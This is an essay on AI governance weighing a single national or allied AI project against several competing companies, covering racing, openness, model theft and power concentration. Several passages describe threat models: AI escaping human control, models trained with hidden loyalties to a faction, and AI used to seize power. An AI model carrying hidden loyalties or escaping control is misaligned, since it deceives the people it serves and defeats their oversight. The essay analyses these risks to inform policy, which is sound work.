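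A world with many AIs also has dangers. If attack is much easier than defence, one hostile system among thousands could do enormous damage. Competition may also favour systems that put growth ahead of human welfare. Suppose that AI-run firms make up half the economy, reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other half spends some of its income on human welfare and grows by 8 per cent. After fifty years the AI-run firms would be two and a half times as large as the rest of the economy. People might then have little influence, even though no one had seized control. Spreading AI widely protects better against a sudden takeover than against this gradual loss of influence.

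### Publishing everything at once

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished between openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, among other things. He expected openness to bring mostly benefits in the short term. In the longer term, he thought that sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, but that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could make the race closer. A leader only three months ahead could not spend six months on safety without losing its place. Bostrom also thought that whether openness is desirable might depend on whose interests count, since people alive today gain more from fast progress than future generations do.

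Gan reached the opposite result for an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. Any discovery then moves all the laboratories forward together, so speed no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each laboratory also takes full account of the danger. If one of *N* laboratories does an extra unit of research, it speeds up everyone's arrival by 1/*N* as much as if they all did, and adds 1/*N* as much hazard. The two fractions cancel, so a laboratory accepts a month's delay whenever the value of that month, *V*, is at least the discount rate *r*.

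That is the same condition as under a common speed limit, so three laboratories in Gan's main scenario slow to the pace that such a limit would produce. If the laboratories only stop competing for customers and keep separate frontiers, the hurdle remains 3*r*, or 0.75 per cent a month, and capability research takes 0.33 per cent of compute instead of 0.06 per cent.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than it seems. In Bostrom's analysis, openness shortens the leader's lead but one developer can still win the race, while in Gan's ideal case no developer has a lead. Partial openness may therefore be more dangerous than either full openness or full secrecy.

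Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of his ideal. Laboratories publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Publishing late gives each laboratory a head start, and in his main scenario a three-month lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33 to about 39 per cent. The model leaves out foreign rivals' use of published research. It also leaves out misuse by criminals, which sharing every capability finding would not prevent.

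The open releases of 2026 are even further from the ideal. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index in September were closed and the next four were open. The developers that release open models are mostly followers, so the leaders still have the same reason to race one another. They also have to stay ahead of models that anyone can download.

### Can the leaders stay ahead?

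Copying threatens the leaders' income, which pays for the next model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month in profit until an open model matches it. The developer recovers only half its investment if that takes three months, but earns $4 billion if it takes eight. Cloutier and colleagues report that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They also describe investors' fear that models will become interchangeable and cheap. A leader under this pressure could spend less on research, which would slow the race, or release new models faster to keep customers, which would speed it up.

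The oligopoly has survived so far because the leaders have usually released better models by the time others match their old ones. Customers also pay for reliability, support and small gains in ability. But if progress at the frontier slowed, even by agreement, others would catch up.

How quickly the leaders lost their lead would depend on how fast the followers could move by themselves. Suppose the leaders agree to develop at half speed while a follower three months behind continues at full speed. The follower catches up after six months. If most of its progress comes from copying, and it could move at only a third of full speed alone, it can close in on the leaders but not pass them while they move at half speed. If the leaders stopped completely, even this slower follower would catch up in nine months. A speed limit is therefore easier to sustain than a pause, and safest when it is faster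 than the followers could go alone. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what that speed is, so the argument over how much of their progress comes from distillation matters for deciding how far the leaders can slow down.

The leaders could lengthen the lag by selling only to customers whose identity they have checked, or by keeping their strongest models for internal use. Either step would give them more room to slow down and would lower the risk of misuse. It would also raise the risk of power concentration, because a few companies would hold the most powerful systems and fewer outsiders could test them.

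Bringing the followers into an agreement would avoid that trade-off. Millions of people can run an open model, but few companies can train one near the frontier. The six named in the American advisory and a handful of others would make a much smaller group than the 27 utilities in INPO. But an agreement not to publish dangerous models would work only if all of them signed, because a single release is enough to spread a capability. A company that is behind also has the most to gain from refusing to sign.

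## Proposals for a single AI project

A government that doubts that rival developers can keep an agreement could replace them with a single project. It could merge the leading companies or shut down all but one. The project would have a monopoly only within one country or alliance, because developers in China would continue.

Supporters of a single AI project otherwise agree on little. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for taking AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction, away from its billionaire owners. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), makes clear that he does not want the state to rescue those owners. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*,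 argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is loose, because the wartime project had no private bomb-makers to absorb, while an AI project would have to take over several large companies and their customers.

The government might be able to create a single project without buying the AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government reserved the most advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

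By December 2026 the American government had not merged any AI projects. In October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one of its leaders to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

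### Racing at home and against China

Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, published one of the most detailed comparisons of a single project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By "Western" they mostly mean American. They expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can also compete. The government could instead slow several companies by law. Competition also sometimes makes companies more careful, since they look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

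Events since then have supported the first of these hopes more than the second and third. The White House accord of 2026 contains no speed limit, and Amodei's proposed law has not been enacted. Companies competed a little on safety in September, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But concern for their reputations did not prevent the incidents that METR documented at all the major companies.

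The effect of a single project on the race with China depends on how it changes the American lead. A country that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems at the most dangerous stage. Merging the American companies would pool their chips and might lengthen the lead. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, a lead of 6 months. If a merger made American development 25 per cent faster, the United States would arrive after 19.2 months and the lead would grow to 10.8. But if China responded by also speeding up 25 per cent, it would arrive after 24 months and the lead would shrink to 4.8. In this example, the merger lengthens the lead only if China speeds up by less than about 19 per cent.

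Hadshar and Davidson gave several reasons why the American gain might be small. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A larger lead might also go unused, because a president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause once the project was ahead.

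Much therefore depends on how hard China is already trying. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. If they are right, China has a lot of room to speed up, and an American project with a wartime name could persuade it to do so. They also warn that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A merger would be one of the few visible signs of intent.

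### Stealing a model

Whoever steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying for its training. With several developers, a thief can choose the least secure. If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance a year of losing their best model, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. The leading models are about equally capable, so stealing any one of the three would be enough. A merged project would have one set of defences, more money to spend on them and closer help from the intelligence agencies.

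A single project would be a more attractive target, so its yearly risk could rise above 10 per cent. It would still be safer than the three companies as long as that risk stayed below 27 per cent. Attackers might also start earlier, before the defences were ready.

Some security risks depend on the total number of people and buildings, which a merger might not reduce. If each person with access had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, three companies with 2,000 such people each would have a 26 per cent combined chance of a leak each year. A merged project that grew to 10,000 such people would have a 39 per cent chance.

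Hadshar and Davidson thought a merger was more likely to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most skilled thieves and would have more reason to steal from a merged project. The case for one project is therefore fairly good on misuse by outsiders but doubtful on the race with China.

The alternative is to secure several projects to the same standard. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security, of which the top two are meant to withstand determined states. Haydn Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company yet met even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the upper levels, the government might vet employees' finances and their relatives abroad, and staff might work in windowless rooms without their phones. A company that did this alone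 would lose researchers to its rivals, so Belfield expected companies to do it only if the government required and helped all of them to. This reasoning supports a common rule as much as a merger.

Theft is a danger. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in the autumn of 2026 and that the FBI arrested a Saudi national. But better security would not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers.

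### One chain of command

People trying to seize power have always needed help. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers, officials and technicians can refuse an order, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems could do their jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need their consent.

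A single project would make this easier because it alone would hold the strongest systems, and no competitor would force it to sell them. If one of three companies kept its best model to itself, it would normally lose customers to the other two, though Anthropic withheld Mythos and remained a leader. Competition also gives ordinary people and organisations better AI sooner and at lower prices, which makes them harder to dominate.

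Another danger is hidden loyalties, where a developer might train a model to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve everybody. Suppose that any one team of experts has a 40 per cent chance of discovering this. If only the developer's own team can examine the model, the loyalty goes undetected 60 per cent of the time. If two rival companies with equal expertise also examine it, that falls to about 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that the developer's own team would report what it found, which is doubtful if its boss planted the loyalty.

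The project would also be close to the government. Several companies have to share the president's attention, but the director of a single project could work with the president daily, and each would have less reason to restrain the other. Having several companies does not fully solve this problem, because they may all answer to the same government, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June showed.

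Opponents sometimes compare a single project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even people who want to do good with it. The concern applies even if the AI itself is not evil. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, refuse or leave, and someone with overwhelming power would no longer depend on them. Such a project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if it treated everyone else well, they would live by its permission, like the slaves of a kind master. Supporters can reply that these harms are possible rather than certain, and that a few competing companies with weak precautions could cause worse ones. Three companies would also be little safeguard against concentrated power if they colluded.

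### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson concluded that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. Their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They thought it would not much reduce the chance of AI escaping human control, since China would speed up in response and law could limit the race between companies without a merger. They also thought the government could help several companies protect their models well enough.

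They listed ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several projects, or to regulate a race between them. China might be unable to respond, perhaps for lack of chips. Somebody might design a single project with reliable checks on its power, although they had not seen a convincing plan. Most importantly, they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers' estimates. The record of 2026 weakens their hope for regulation, but the government's refusal to publish how it tests models supports their fear about power.

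They also answered the argument that, because a merger is inevitable, people might as well help design a good one. Rising costs lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose selling AGI would earn $100 billion and training it costs $40 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would each earn $50 billion and make a profit of $10 billion. A third would reduce each company's share to $33 billion, less than the cost of training. The market therefore supports two developers, even though one could train AGI for half the total cost.

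A company might also gain a monopoly by using AI to automate its own research and pulling so far ahead that nobody could catch up. The government could limit such a lead by requiring the company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the company sell rivals the weights of any model that took no more than a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as its best. These rules would preserve an oligopoly, but they would also give thieves more targets, because more organisations would hold powerful weights.

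### Limiting what the project may do

If a government does want one project, it could limit the project to the most expensive and dangerous part of AI development. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, called pre-training, and then adapt it for particular uses. Hadshar and Davidson suggested a project that does only pre-training and safety tests. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which the companies would adapt and compete to sell.

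Belfield proposed a similar project that would transfer its models to licensed companies or public agencies. He compared it to a plant that enriches uranium for many power stations while inspectors make sure that nobody diverts the uranium. For AI, inspectors would check that licensees did not copy a model or train it in dangerous skills.

The arrangement would bring back competition in price and service, but it would leave one point of control, and the project could refuse a model to a company that had annoyed the president. The project would also need strong AI agents of its own to find out what its models can do, so it would hold dangerous abilities even if it never sold them. Hadshar and Davidson noted more generally that a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly sells them because a rule requires it to, and a later government can change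 the rule.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to merge, focused on what happens inside the project. She proposed that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or forbid each new training run. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. An employee with a safety concern could stay anonymous while a representative argued the case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Her model for urgent warnings was CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to carry the most important intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

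Such a channel might have carried the engineers' objections to the officials who launched Challenger. It helps when leaders would act on a danger if they knew about it, but much less when they know and want to go ahead. A board can restrain a president only if somebody enforces its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted plans for responding to an attempted seizure of power from within, and she urged the project's leaders to keep open the option of giving up the race.

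### Bringing in allies

Another way to check the project is to give other countries a part in it, as Belfield's American-led partnership would. He compared three kinds of project on seven qualities, ranking them from first to third on each.

| Quality | Private companies | American government alone | American-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
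| Safe against accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the alliance first on five of the seven criteria but last on feasibility, though these rankings are based on his own judgement. He models the alliance on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from several allied countries. The F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. He would begin with a pilot project and bring in the private companies only if it went well.

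If the United States shut its allies out, they could withhold resources the project needs. A Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and Canada and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Including allies would also make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, which might calm China. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was kept secret from Congress and the vice president.

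Belfield, though, expected the American government to make the decisions after consulting the others. Allies could protest or withdraw. The threat to withdraw would be strong while the project needed their chips and money, but much weaker once it had a system that made those contributions unnecessary.

The philosopher William MacAskill tried to solve this problem in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, which countries founded in the 1960s to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members voted in proportion to their use of the system, and an American company called COMSAT managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly own a valuable technology that one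 of them dominates, though a satellite network could never have given its owners control of the world.

MacAskill's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project in their territory and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that kept to its rules, and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies.

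Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States might meet the first condition alone, because companies would get no votes with their shares. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and non-voting shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Six of the nine founders would still have to agree, so any four allies could block a decision. The allies could never pass a major decision against the United States, since they would not have enough votes.

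Technical measures would protect the allies if the United States ignored a vote. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could switch all of them off. The project would encrypt its models' weights and split the key, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated. MacAskill admitted that the United States might refuse to give others such a switch. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

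He also wanted the project to train models three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to pause and restart at will, even for a few months at a time. The danger is that a project could speed up as planned and never slow down, for the political reason that Hadshar and Davidson gave. MacAskill has since become more hesitant. He explained in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, that he now thinks it more likely that self-improving AI will advance less explosively and that ordinary commercial pressure will make AI reliable. Forethought does not plan to continue this line of work.

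### If the project became a government

The speed of progress matters so much because it might determine how much power the leading project gains. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar considered what would happen if AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence. Whoever ran the first project would decide what the system obeyed, and might use it to automate most of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would in effect be a world government, and the people running it would hand power back only if they chose to.

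If that is possible, how the project is governed matters more than how efficient it is. MacAskill and Hadshar preferred governments to companies, because company boards aren't designed to hold political power, and several democracies to one, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. They wanted the first arrangement to expire after a fixed period, as Intelsat's did, so that people could write a better one with AI's help. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed, since otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would need benefits and credible promises, or they might attack it before it was finished.

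MacAskill and Hadshar claimed only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall. They thought a private company was the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over by force. The argument weakens if progress is slower, because a project that others can match within months could not rule the world.

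### Weighing one danger against another

People who accept all of these arguments can still disagree about a merger, depending on how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. Suppose this chance is 8 per cent with three companies, and a merger would halve it to 4 but raise the chance of a small group seizing power from 2 per cent to 7. The merger removes 4 percentage points of one risk and adds 5 of the other, so it is worthwhile only if losing control is at least 1.25 times as bad as a seizure of power. If the chance of losing control is instead 40 per cent and the merger halves it to 20, it removes 20 points and still adds 5, so it is worthwhile unless a seizure of power is more than four times as bad as losing control. Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of under 10 per cent is near the first case.

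The halving is an assumption too. If China responded by racing harder, the merger might add the 5 points without removing any of the danger. People can use AI to seize power only if it obeys them, so the risk of dictatorship matters less to the comparison the more likely it is that nobody can control AI.

| | One Western project | Three companies | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to race at home | Low, except between teams | High unless a common rule binds them | High and hard to regulate |
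| Chance to slow down at a dangerous moment | Good, if the lead is long and the leaders want to | Needs a law or an agreement | Very small |
| Theft of the best model | One target, well defended and much sought after | Thief can choose the weakest | Little need to steal if the weights are public |
| Seizure of power by insiders | No equal to expose or resist it | Two rivals can, unless they collude | Hardest to carry out |
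| Public access to strong AI | At the project's discretion | Companies compete to sell it | Anyone with enough chips |

These entries assume someone competent is in charge. A president would probably choose the head of an American project, and might value loyalty above knowledge of the risks. One bad appointment could then affect all frontier development, whereas a bad chief executive affects one company. A slow and badly organised project would be safer in one respect, since dangerous systems would arrive later, unless China built them first. Hadshar and Davidson thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement was larger than the difference between one project and several. Both arrangements also depend on the same government, which would have to run the single project or regulate the companies.

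A merger is also hard to undo. A government can combine three companies at any time, but once it has pooled their staff, chips and models, it would struggle to create three equal rivals again, and a project that had gained great power might not allow it to try. This is a reason to wait, but waiting risks leaving the decision to an emergency. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would step in anyway, in a hurry and without its allies. MacAskill drafted a treaty for his proposed international project partly so that governments would have a better option ready if opinion suddenly changed.
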